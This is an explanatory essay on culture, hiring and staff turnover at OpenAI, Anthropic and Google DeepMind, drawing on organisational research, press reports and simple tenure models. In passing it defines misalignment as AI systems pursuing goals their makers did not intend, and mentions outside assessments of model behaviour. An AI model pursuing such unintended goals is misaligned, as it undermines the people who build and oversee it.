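# Internal Culture and Social Selection at Fast-Growing AI Companies

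## What is a company's culture, and what can outsiders know of it?

A company's culture consists of its members' shared ways of working, stated values, and unquestioned assumptions. Outsiders have reason to care about it when the company's decisions affect them, and few firms' decisions have wider effects than those of the frontier AI companies (also called labs), which train AI models at or near the highest current capability. The law settles part of what these companies may do, but much of the rest depends on their staff, for instance on whether an engineer who sees a worrying test result reports it and whether the manager wants to hear about it.

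### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco. Its founders included Sam Altman, now its chief executive, and Elon Musk. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outdoes people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the non-profit set up a for-profit arm to take investors' money. Since October 2025 that arm has been a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit appoints the corporation's board but owns only a minority of the shares. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank.

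OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 later that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. The Financial Times, citing two unnamed sources, reported that it had about 4,500 by March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to Republic World's *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026).

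Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei had fallen out personally. OpenAI's announcement of the departures in December 2020 described a friendly parting with colleagues who wanted to do more research and less product work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, gives the company's purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

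Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026. Buying them brings little control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, elects most of the board, and a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Employees get a special class of share with a vote on a few questions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded after a close reading of the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, what the staff believe can affect who governs the company.

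Anthropic's headcount is less clear than one would expect. According to Pasricha, the company grew from 85 people to 300 during 2023, so at least seven in ten of its staff at the end of that year were in their first year there. In October 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez put the number at 3,500 in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*. Six weeks later, Nolan put it at more than 5,000.

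Revenue provides a rough check on headcount. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, put revenue per employee at $6.6 million at the end of September, dividing the last twelve months' revenue by the latest reported headcount. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, restates figures from the filing that imply revenue of about $35.3 billion for those twelve months, or about 5,300 employees. This is an inference, and it depends heavily on the period used, because revenue was growing so fast that the twelve months to June (about $19.7 billion) would give only 3,000. But Fried's figure is for September, so the higher count fits better, and the 3,500 may be out of date. Databases do not settle such questions, since they often draw on the same reports. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, for example, compiles its staff numbers from company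 disclosures and the press.

Google DeepMind, the home of the Gemini models, has no shares of its own, and its parent can reorganize it at will. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI group, Google Brain, in 2023. Google DeepMind states its mission on its website as "Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". In August 2026 Google concentrated its AI leadership in California to compete better with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Google said that London remained an important hub. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the division's chief technology officer, became its senior vice president, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up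 AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Alphabet, the parent company, publishes one headcount for the whole group, so outsiders have to estimate the division's size from indirect evidence. For example, Time magazine reported in August 2024 that nearly 200 signatures on a staff letter against military contracts made up about 5% of Google DeepMind, which implies around 4,000 people.

### Schein's three levels

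Edgar Schein, a social psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the best-known account of what culture consists of in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985). He sorted culture into levels by how easy they are to observe. Anthropic has an example of each.

Visible practices, which Schein called artifacts, are the surface of a culture. They include meetings, office layouts, dress, jargon and anything else a visitor could film. Schein warned that artifacts are easy to see but hard to interpret. For example, every two weeks Dario Amodei talks to the company for about an hour, with a document of three or four pages, on subjects from product strategy to geopolitics. Staff call the meeting the "DVQ", for Dario Vision Quest. It might be a chief executive being unusually frank, or a very effective way of getting thousands of people to think alike. Quiroz-Gutierrez likens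 it to the "radical transparency" that Ray Dalio promoted at the investment firm Bridgewater, and notes that some critics think a no-holds-barred style can make employees more guarded.

Stated values lie beneath the practices. They are the reasons an organisation gives for what it does, such as Anthropic's public-benefit purpose. They are the easiest part of a culture to quote, and an observer can learn from them what the members want others to think guides them, and perhaps what they want to think themselves.

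Schein put the core of culture at the third level, in assumptions that members take for granted. These start life as somebody's proposal. A founder argues that the company should do things a certain way, the group tries it, and it works. After it has worked enough times people stop arguing for it, and eventually a newcomer who questions it seems not so much wrong as confused. A candidate at Anthropic is the belief in scaling: that models get better in a predictable way as their makers add computing power and data. Four of the seven founders were among the authors of the paper that made the case, and they left OpenAI ten months after it came out; Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, describes the company as focused on that one bet from the start. In 2021 it was a bet that someone could decline. For a person who joins a company of thousands that the bet has made rich, it is closer to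 the weather. (Hobart does not mention Schein; whether scaling has really sunk to the third level at Anthropic is a matter of interpretation.)

Nobody can learn a company's assumptions from its website, because the people who hold them do not think them worth writing down. Schein advised looking for places where practice and stated values do not match, and asking what the members must be taking for granted for the mismatch not to bother them.

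### Terms for what happens inside

An informal norm is an unwritten rule that people maintain through approval, disapproval and example. A company can have a written procedure for raising concerns and an informal norm against using it in the week before a launch. Social selection is the process by which hiring, promotion and departures change the kinds of people in an organisation. It can transform a company even if nobody there changes their mind. Conformity pressure is anything that makes people voice the group's view or stay silent, regardless of what they believe.

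Retaliation means harming an employee's job, pay or standing because they raised a concern. The reason for the harm is difficult to establish. An outsider who reads about dismissals, such as those at OpenAI in October 2026, learns that people lost their jobs but has to judge between competing accounts of why.

Decoupling is a gap between an organisation's formal policies and its daily work, or between those policies and their intended ends. Suppose a company's rules require a safety test before each release. If staff skip the test when time is short, their work departs from the policy. If they run it faithfully every time but it cannot detect the danger it is meant to catch, they follow the policy without achieving its purpose. Openly rewriting the rules is different from both. Anthropic did this in 2026 when it dropped a pledge to stop training beyond a certain level of capability unless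 it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that critics saw a move away from the company's founding identity, and that Anthropic cited competition and the lack of regulation. Even if the change was bad, the company made it publicly, whereas decoupling is usually harder to see.

### Why agreement is hard to read

In a podcast interview in February 2026, Dario Amodei said that he spends a third of his time, maybe 40%, making sure Anthropic's culture is good, and that everyone there has faith that the others are "working for the right reason". Suppose this is accurate, and that an observer at the company would hear nearly everyone agree about the mission. That agreement could have come about in at least three ways.

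Apparent agreement among employees could result from selection, if they already held the same views when they joined. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan reports, and many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good and that came to rank AI among the most neglected risks. Employees may instead have arrived with doubts and been persuaded by arguments they heard at the DVQ and elsewhere. Or they may still have doubts but be afraid to voice them because they think it is too risky.

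Employees may agree because they are afraid to object, because they joined with the same views, or because they were persuaded. These cases look the same from outside but call for different responses. Frightened staff already know what is wrong, so a safe channel for speaking up might bring it out. Such a channel does nothing when sincere people all arrived with the same blind spot, because they have no hidden objection to report. If staff were persuaded, the right response depends on whether they heard the opposing arguments.

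Selection, persuasion and fear could each explain why people at a company agree, and in principle one can tell them apart by following people over time. If selection explains the agreement, new hires should already hold the company's views on their first day. If persuasion does, individuals should change their views during their first months and mostly keep the new ones after they leave. If fear does, people should say different things anonymously than under their own names, and different things again once they have left and have nothing to fear. Real cases will be mixtures. For example, a newcomer may be sincerely persuaded by a debate in which many others were too afraid to speak. All these tests also need information about individuals that companies have and outsiders mostly lack.

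### What outsiders have to go on

Much of what the public knows about a company's culture comes from people who left. Nolan's report that Anthropic has at times struggled to hold on to its safety-conscious culture rests on three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of AI that puts safety and humans at the centre. The five sources may be right, but they are not a random sample of more than 5,000 people. Suppose 1,000 people have left a company, 100 of them unhappy, and one in five of the unhappy talk to a reporter but only one in a hundred of the contented do. The reporter hears from 20 critics and 9 admirers. If the reporter treats them as typical, they will conclude that about two-thirds of leavers were unhappy, when the true share is one in ten. The reporter could also underestimate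 discontent if contracts or unsold shares keep most of the unhappy quiet.

Memoirs are also shaped by hindsight and by the writer's wish to have been right. They are not always hostile. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after about a year, published a largely warm one. Current staff have their own reasons to praise the company, since they like their colleagues and want promotion, and many own shares that would lose value if its reputation suffered. Chief executives have a reason to praise the culture too, because it is partly their own work.

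Leaked messages are useful because their writers were not addressing the public. But someone chose which ones to leak, and may have left out replies that would change their meaning. Open letters show how many people signed, but employees deciding whether to sign can see who already has and guess who will notice if they don't. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board brought back Altman, whom it had just dismissed. The count does not show how many signed from conviction. An anonymous survey would be better evidence of that, provided that staff trust the anonymity, but the employer usually runs it, picks the questions and decides whether anyone outside sees the answers.

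Legal documents are firmer evidence, but they have limits. A contract shows exactly what a company could do to an employee who talks, but not whether it would. Lawsuits can force out emails that nobody meant to publish, but each side's lawyers select what helps their client, and a complaint contains only allegations until a court rules, which a settlement may prevent. Statutory accounts are a good source of numbers. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) uses the company's British accounts to report an average of 110 staff and total staff costs of £258 million, mostly salaries and share awards. These figures show how much a person there might have to lose, but not whether they speak up.

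Securities filings are more reliable than press releases because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. But they are also written to sell shares and avoid lawsuits. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that the first public version of Anthropic's filing left the share price and total computing commitments blank. Mowshowitz found much of the filing repetitious boilerplate and thought it played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that Anthropic would sound like a normal business. Filings can also overstate danger, since lawyers list every conceivable risk to protect the company later. A warning of catastrophe in a prospectus is therefore weak evidence of what the staff fear.

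Nearly all these sources miss the ordinary case, in which an employee raises a worry, a manager deals with it, and no outsider hears of it because both have a duty of confidentiality. Outsiders also don't hear about the employee who thinks of raising a worry and lets it drop. The public record consists largely of disputes that went badly enough to become known outside the company, and readers can't tell from the record alone how many others went well or never started.

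A newer arrangement lets outsiders work inside a company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine the company's models and safeguards from within, under protocols that cover discussions with employees. One of the four will have six people there for four months and may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The assessors will study the models' behaviour, so anything they learn about the staff will be incidental. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

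## Who is hired, who stays and who leaves?

The American psychologist Benjamin Schneider based a theory of organisations on social selection. When he began, most of his colleagues explained behaviour at work by the situation, such as the pay scheme, the boss and the design of the job. Schneider (1982), in *Interactional Psychology and Organizational Behavior*, objected that people pick settings that suit them and quit those that don't, so the situation a worker faces consists largely of other people who made the same choice.

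His 1987 article "The People Make the Place" sets out the full theory. A founder with certain goals and a certain temperament sets up an organisation to match. Outsiders apply if it seems to suit people like them (attraction). The organisation, usually through its existing staff, picks the applicants who have the qualities it wants (selection). Some hires fit badly and leave sooner than the rest (attrition). The next applicants see and are interviewed by those who stayed, so the cycle repeats from a narrower base, even if nobody intends this or is persuaded of anything.

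Schneider thought the result was bad for organisations, because people who are too alike may fail to innovate. At a company founded on worry about AI, the cycle could preserve that worry long after the founders have stopped interviewing candidates, but it could also leave the company with employees who all overlook the same things.

### How alike are the people in one organisation?

Schneider, Smith and colleagues (1998), in *Personality and organizations*, tested the end result of the cycle. They compared the scores of about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations, in a broad range of industries, on the Myers-Briggs questionnaire, which places people on four scales such as introversion to extraversion. If the theory were false, average scores should hardly differ between organisations. The researchers used a multivariate analysis of variance to measure how much of the variation on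 all four scales together lay between organisations rather than within them. The employer accounted for 24% of the variation, or 16% after allowing for differences between industries.

There was an effect, but most of the variation in personality was still among managers of the same organisation. Because the study covered a single point in time, it could not show that managers within each organisation had become more alike, or which of the three steps was responsible for the effect.

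A later European replication, *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, is less favourable to Schneider. It covered 2,745 managers from 165 organisations in 30 countries. Personality again differed between organisations, but this time the researchers also directly measured agreement among managers in the same organisation. It was only 10–39%, compared with 56–68% within countries. The researchers concluded that the old warnings about sameness had been unnecessary.

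Tests of the separate steps have mixed results too. In *Do People Make the Place?*, an early test of attraction, people received offers from two organisations and chose one. Of the needs measured, only the need for achievement differed between the two groups. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* examined who stays and found no support for the theory. However, the Fox School of Business (2018) reported that its professor In-Sue Oh and colleagues found that organisations do become more homogeneous over time.

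Nearly all this research is about personality, but what matters at an AI company is mostly belief, and people with very different personalities can share the belief that AI might kill everyone. Giberson, Resick and Dickson (2005), in *Embedding Leader Characteristics*, come a little closer. They compared personal values as well as personality among chief executives and 467 employees of 32 organisations, and also found evidence of similarity within organisations. Beliefs about AI might sort people more strongly than personality does, because a company can ask about them and an applicant can read the founders' essays before applying. But beliefs can also change after someone is hired, while personality seldom does. The European researchers' review of earlier work also cites several studies in which a person's occupation mattered more than the employer. If that is true here, some of what looks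 like one AI company's culture is common to machine-learning researchers everywhere.

### What interviewers mean by fit

Selection is the step a company controls most directly. Rivera (2012), in *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, studied selection at elite banks, law firms and consultancies. She interviewed 120 people who did the hiring, 40 from each industry, and spent nine months as an unpaid recruiting intern at one firm, where she sat in on meetings where the firm chose among candidates, but not on job interviews. She had set out to study gender, but changed her subject when she noticed how often interviewers judged candidates by similarity.

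More than half of the interviewers ranked "fit" as the most important criterion at the interview stage, above analytical thinking and communication. By fit they mostly meant hobbies, background and manner, rather than shared values about work. Rivera showed them invented résumés, including one for a "Blake" who had good grades, relevant experience and a taste for lacrosse, squash and rowing. A hiring manager at a self-described scrappy law firm rejected him because of the sports, while a human-resources manager at an old-money investment bank picked him because of them. About four-fifths of interviewers used some form of what they called the airplane test, which asks whether they would want to be stuck in an airport with the candidate. Few had any other measure of what suited the firm, so they compared candidates with themselves.

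The interviewers Rivera studied often said that their work was "not rocket science" and that new hires would learn the skills in training, so they felt free to choose on other grounds. A company hiring people to train frontier models has less of that freedom. In a later talk, reported by Kellogg Insight, Rivera said that hiring for fit can improve retention and productivity when done well, but that most organisations choose people who share their background when they should look for people who share their values.

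### Anthropic's culture interview

Anthropic asks every candidate about values in a culture interview, conducted by an employee the company has nominated, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the decision sent the stock to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that might reduce revenue. A former employee explained that the company suggests the questions but does not fully script them. Candidates also have to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it.

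It is unclear when Anthropic began asking the stock question. Two former employees told Axios that it was not previously part of the process, while posts on Blind, a site where tech workers write anonymously, put it in 2025 interviews. The culture interview is as old as the company, according to its president, Daniela Amodei. Early interviewers may have had no need to ask about money, because in 2021 Anthropic had a safety team and no product, and a person who wanted to get rich had easier options. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) reports that the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million by the company's first day of trading. An offer like that attracts people whatever they think about AI risk, so interviewers have to do more of the sorting. A source told Axios that Dario Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining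 for the right reasons, although he had said publicly in February that everyone at the company had faith in one another's reasons.

Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, describes five rounds of interviews at Anthropic in which candidates may not use AI. According to the article, the culture interviewer can come from any department and can veto even a candidate who passed every technical round. Candidates who discuss only surface-level product risks seldom get through, while a well-argued challenge to the company counts strongly in a candidate's favour. If that last point is right, it helps guard against hiring only people who agree with the company. But an interviewer could still favour an applicant who thinks Anthropic's safety rules are too weak over one who thinks worries about AI risk are overblown. The company would then hire critics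 who all share its main assumption, that AI risk is serious.

Rivera's findings also suggest a risk that interviewers with a veto and a loose script will judge answers by what they would have said themselves. Anthropic's interviews concern ethics rather than pastimes such as squash, which featured in Rivera's study, but an interviewer could still mistake a familiar way of talking about ethics for sincerity. For example, people who have spent years in effective altruism would recognise each other's vocabulary within minutes.

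It is also hard to test sincerity with a question that candidates know in advance. One writer on Blind said they had answered honestly that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like it. Other candidates can read that post and learn what not to say. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews before applying to top AI companies, according to Bloomberg reporting that Axios cites. The question probably still screens out people who find it silly and people who won't pretend, but it may do very little to screen out well-prepared candidates who want the money.

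Google now lets candidates use its Gemini models in technical interviews and judges how well they work with them, Huxiu reports. This selects for a skill, so it should leave the mix of beliefs about AI risk roughly the same among those hired as among the applicants.

### Pledges, and a message to the losing bidder

A pledge to donate shares costs an employee more than an answer in an interview. In 2025, Anthropic's careers page, *Join the team*, listed a one-to-one match on employees' donations of their shares, up to 25% of the grant. Early employees had better terms, with a three-to-one match on up to half of their shares. The match is optional, so it selects people by attracting them rather than screening them out. It makes a share worth up to twice as much to someone who plans to give most of their wealth away, but adds nothing for someone who plans to keep everything. Anthropic can therefore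 outbid a rival for committed donors at the same headline pay. Donors still have a reason to want the company to succeed, because their charities get less if the shares fall.

Amodei also tries to use recruitment to change other companies. When a candidate accepts an offer because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He wrote in November 2026 that he has "recruited thousands of candidates" and that many joined for such a reason. The intended effect, he said at a conference in 2024, is that a rival that has heard the same explanation five times "gets really sick of it" and soon has a team doing the same thing. Fore reports that Amodei thinks the practice has often made rivals look harder at Anthropic's policies. The rivals' account is missing, and it would be difficult to separate the effect of these messages from that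 of regulators, journalists and the rivals' own staff.

If the request works and every company adopts the practice, candidates will have less reason to prefer Anthropic for it, which weakens the sorting that Anthropic benefits from. Amodei would presumably count that as a success. If the request fails, the sorting continues, and OpenAI and Google go without the worried researchers who join Anthropic.

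### The split of 2021 and the departures of 2024

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company. Time (2023) described Dario and Daniela Amodei as diplomatic about why they left, though they suggested that they had a different vision for AI safety. Dario hoped that Anthropic's existence would make other organisations "become more like us". According to Schneider's theory, a split like this has a lasting effect on both companies. OpenAI lost a group of senior people who would have hired and promoted others, and Anthropic began with founders who had all left the same employer over much the same disagreement.

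The next large loss that outsiders could see came in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, said in August that of about 30 people there who had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, only about 16 were left. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the departures were not coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." Those who had gone included the co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, and Jan Leike, who had led a team on controlling superhuman AI together with Sutskever. (OpenAI dissolved that team after Leike left.)

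The count is an estimate by one critic of the company, and it depends on whom he regarded as working on the subject. He said that he could not speak to everyone's reasons, and that some who remained had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Schulman, for example, said when he left for Anthropic that he wanted to concentrate on alignment research and that OpenAI had not failed to support it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

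Losing 14 people out of 30 was unusual for OpenAI, judging by a rough comparison with 2025 figures from SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks tech workers' careers. SignalFire found that 67% of OpenAI's hires were still there after two years, which implies a loss of about 18% a year. At that rate, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a year, and Kokotajlo counted 14 in less time than that. Even if he miscounted by several people, these researchers were leaving much faster than OpenAI's staff in general. Their departures changed the team a great deal but hardly affected the average opinion across the company, because 14 people were less than 2% of the roughly 770 employees OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

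The retention and transfer figures that writers still quote about Anthropic also come from SignalFire. Huxiu repeated them in June 2026, reporting that 80% of Anthropic's staff stay for at least two years, the highest rate among its peers, and that engineers are 8 times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and 11 times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire put DeepMind's retention only slightly lower, at 78%. The figures date from mid-2025, and anyone who had been at Anthropic for two years by then had joined by mid-2023. The company ended 2023 with only 300 people, and it is not yet known whether the thousands who came later will stay as long. The figures also don't show motives. An engineer might join Anthropic, or stay there, for its principles or because its shares were rising faster.

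### Hiring against departures

Routine hiring may matter more than resignations over safety, although the resignations are what make news. A hypothetical company illustrates why. It has 100 staff, half of them worried about AI risk. Its headcount doubles every year, and only a fifth of new hires are worried. Worried and unworried staff leave at the same rate of 10% a year, which is close to SignalFire's figure for Anthropic.

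In the first year 10 people leave, 5 of them worried, which leaves 45 worried people out of 90. The company then hires 110 people, 22 of them worried, to reach 200. Now 67 of the 200 are worried, or about a third. In the second year 20 people leave and 220 join, and the company ends with 104 worried people out of 400, or 26%.

Suppose instead that worried employees leave at 25% a year while the others still leave at 10%. After two years the worried share is 23%, only three percentage points lower than if both groups left at 10%. The difference is small because new hires far outnumber leavers. The table shows this case and a few variations.

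| Headcount | Worried share of new hires | Worried staff leaving each year | Worried share after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles yearly | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| Doubles yearly | 20% | 25% | 23% |
| Doubles yearly | 50% | 25% | 47% |
| Stays at 100 | 20% | 10% | 44% |
| Stays at 100 | 20% | 25% | 34% |

When the company hires worried people in the old proportion, it keeps nearly its original balance even though they quit at 25% a year. Departures matter more when growth stops. In a company that stays at 100 people, the faster exits lower the worried group's share by ten percentage points, compared with three in the company that doubles. Doubling is a reasonable assumption, since OpenAI doubled in 2023 and Anthropic more than tripled that year.

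In the first case, the number of worried people rose from 50 to 104, but their share fell by almost half. A long-time employee could therefore be right that the company has become less focused on safety, and a manager could also be right that it employs more safety-minded people than ever.

The example leaves out two things, and both make departures more important. It counts every employee equally, although a head of research who leaves takes away more influence than a new graduate who does. It also treats the mix of new hires as fixed, whereas in Schneider's theory the people who stay choose who joins. If new hires mirrored the remaining staff, growth would not dilute the worried employees' share, but if those employees left at 25% a year, departures alone would reduce it to 41% after two years. Who interviews candidates therefore matters a good deal. A company that wanted to preserve its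 founders' worry while doubling every year would do well to choose interviewers who share that worry, although this would bring the sameness that Schneider warned about.

### Should worried people join?

People who think AI may be catastrophic have to decide whether to work at a company that builds it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He announced that he would help design Claude's character and the written specification of how it should behave. He thinks, though he says he is uncertain, that working inside a frontier company may be the most useful thing he can do for safety at present. He is substantially more worried about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that their makers did not intend) than the typical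 person at Anthropic, leaders included.

One more worried person among 5,300 staff raises the worried share by only about 0.02 percentage points, so if joining does good, it is because of the particular job. A few people write the document that shapes how Claude behaves towards its many users, and one of them could make a difference that the hundredth engineer on a data pipeline could not. The case for joining is much weaker for someone who would take any open job and hope to improve the culture.

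Carlsmith raises several objections to his own choice. People absorb the views of those around them. A salary and shares make it less comfortable to push for something that would hurt the company commercially (he decided to accept shares for now and keep reviewing the decision). And when someone known for worrying about AI joins a company, outsiders may trust it more than it deserves. In response, he commits to speak up about misalignment and regulation and to keep writing independently, needing the company's approval only for some work about Anthropic itself. He also commits to say so publicly and leave if he comes to think he should.

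These commitments help more with the last objection, that working for a company endorses it, than with the first, that the job would change a person's judgement. People who openly disagree with their employer do little to endorse it. But a promise to leave when they think they should is only as good as their judgement, which the job might have changed by then. Before their first day, they could write down what would make them resign and give the list to a friend outside the company.

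*It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, a short post on a forum for effective altruists, raises an objection that Carlsmith's reasons for joining hardly address. Those reasons concern how well a company builds powerful AI, while the post questions whether a company should hold such power at all. It assumes that artificial general intelligence may arrive very soon, and complains that the community has often concentrated on misuse by bad actors and on misalignment when it should also consider conflict and an enormous concentration of power. Even supposedly good actors might lock in their own values. If so, a conscientious staff would not remove the danger and might make it worse, because the company would be better at its work and people would be less inclined to stop it.

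The two sides also disagree about what would happen if the worried person turned the job down. Those in favour of joining expect someone less careful to take it. Their opponents expect the company to struggle to recruit, because many able researchers want to work among people who take the risks seriously. Both could be right in different years. In 2021, a refusal by the safety community would have left Anthropic with hardly anyone to hire, since most of its early staff came from there. In 2026 it can hire from almost anywhere, and parts of that community have turned against it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think a catastrophe that kills everybody is more likely to come from Anthropic than from any of its rivals. If young researchers come to share this view, fewer worried people will apply, and their share of new hires will fall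 even if Anthropic doesn't change how it interviews.

Current employees face a harder version of the choice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026 over safety, drew far more attention by leaving than most employees get by staying. Such an exit can warn outsiders, and the threat of one may give a valued researcher some leverage over managers. Once the researcher leaves, that leverage is gone, and the company loses someone who might have interviewed future candidates.

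## How are unwritten rules passed on when most staff are new?

People who join a company usually learn its informal norms from colleagues who already follow them. They notice which messages get a quick answer, what people joke about, and what happens to someone who disagrees with the boss. This works best when there are few newcomers. At a frontier AI company that doubles its staff within a year, a new hire may be learning the norms from a colleague who arrived a month earlier and learned them from someone equally new.

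### How long has the typical employee been there?

Suppose a company's headcount grows at a steady rate g, and employees leave at a rate d however long they have been there. (Both are continuous yearly rates, like interest that compounds at every moment.) At a time t years ago, headcount was e^(−gt) times what it is today, and a share e^(−dt) of the people there then still remain. The share of today's staff with more than t years' service is therefore e^(−(g + d)t). Setting that share to one half gives

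median tenure = ln 2 / (g + d),

where ln 2 is about 0.693.

A company that grows from 40 people to 5,000 in four years doubles in size about every seven months. If nobody left, half the staff would have been there for less than seven months. If 10% left each year, the median time at the company would fall only to a little over six months, because growth is much faster than departures.

Anthropic has followed a similar path. It had 85 people at the start of 2023 and more than 5,000 in late November 2026, by Nolan's count, so it doubled about every eight months. SignalFire's retention figure for the company implies that about 10% of staff leave each year. With those rates, the formula gives a median tenure of about seven months, and only one employee in ten would have been there for two years.

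The investor Paul Kedrosky puts Anthropic's median tenure at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He calculated this from the company's youth and growth, much like the estimate above, so it isn't independent confirmation. Leaving departures aside, median tenure is the time since the company was half its present size. The two estimates can differ because growth is uneven and the median depends mostly on recent growth. If Kedrosky is right, Anthropic had about 2,700 people in February 2026, which anyone with a staff directory from that month could check.

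OpenAI offers a better test of the formula because one of its employees reported how his tenure ranked. Calvin French-Owen joined in May 2024, when the company had just over 1,000 people. A year later it had more than 3,000 and he was "in the top 30% by tenure", he wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025). If a company triples in a year and nobody leaves, a third of its staff will have been there for more than a year. At the departure rate SignalFire found for OpenAI, the share would be 27%. French-Owen's 30% falls between the two. From the same figures, median tenure at OpenAI in mid-2025 works out to about six and a half months.

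### Growth in a simulated company

In a 1991 article, "Keeping the Faith", the sociologists J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll used a computer simulation to study how a culture survives changes in staff. Each simulated employee has a score for how fully they have taken on the values that management wants. New hires arrive with varied scores, managers and co-workers then influence them, and people who fit badly are more likely to leave. The simulated cultures generally settled at a stable level despite growth and turnover. Turnover could even help, since it removed the people who fitted worst.

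The result follows from the assumptions, and Harrison and Carroll did not test it on a real company. A simpler version without the selective departures illustrates the effect of growth. Suppose employees are scored from 0 to 100 on how fully they have adopted the company's norms, newcomers average 50, and training and talks by the leaders close half of each person's remaining gap to 100 every six months. A company of constant size that replaces a tenth of its people each year will settle at an average of about 96. One that doubles every eight months, with the same rate of departures, will settle at about 77.

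That score is lower but stable, and the company can raise it by choosing its recruits more carefully. If newcomers average 80 instead of 50, the growing company's score rises by about 14 points, to 91. The same improvement raises the score of the company of constant size by only 2 points. Screening for values, as Anthropic does in its culture interviews, therefore has a much larger effect at a company that is growing fast.

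If the leaders instead go quiet and staff learn only from one another, each new intake pulls the average down towards 50. Colleagues who influence each other equally move towards their common average without raising it. The gap between the average and 50 halves every ln 2 / (g + d), the same expression as for median tenure. For the company that doubles every eight months, this is about seven months. A culture that started at 96 would be at 73 after seven months and below 62 after fourteen.

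Influence between colleagues is seldom equal. A respected veteran may shape thirty newcomers without changing in return, which is the role the leaders played in the first version. A fast-growing company needs a stable influence of this kind, which could be a founder, a group of long-serving staff or a written document that people actually read. Without one, the company will soon have whatever norms its recruits brought with them.

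### When the founders' model changes

The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley in the 1990s. Its researchers asked founders whether they had had "an organizational model or blueprint in mind" when they started the firm, and asked the current chief executives a similar question. They classified the answers by what was supposed to keep employees at the firm (love of the firm, interesting work or money), how the firm chose people, and how it controlled their work.

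One common pattern, the commitment model, combined an almost familial bond with hiring for cultural fit and control by peers. Another, the star model, meant hiring elite people for their long-term potential, giving them challenging work and trusting their professional judgement. Anthropic looks like a mixture of the two, though nobody has formally classified it.

In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) used annual turnover figures from 101 of the firms and found that the more the current chief executive's model differed from the founder's, the more people left. They estimated that yearly turnover was about 4 percentage points higher at a firm that had changed in all three respects than at a firm that had changed in none. This estimate seems too low. Their equation predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the difference between two square roots. Squaring each prediction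 before subtracting gives about 14 points, more than the sample's average turnover of 13% a year.

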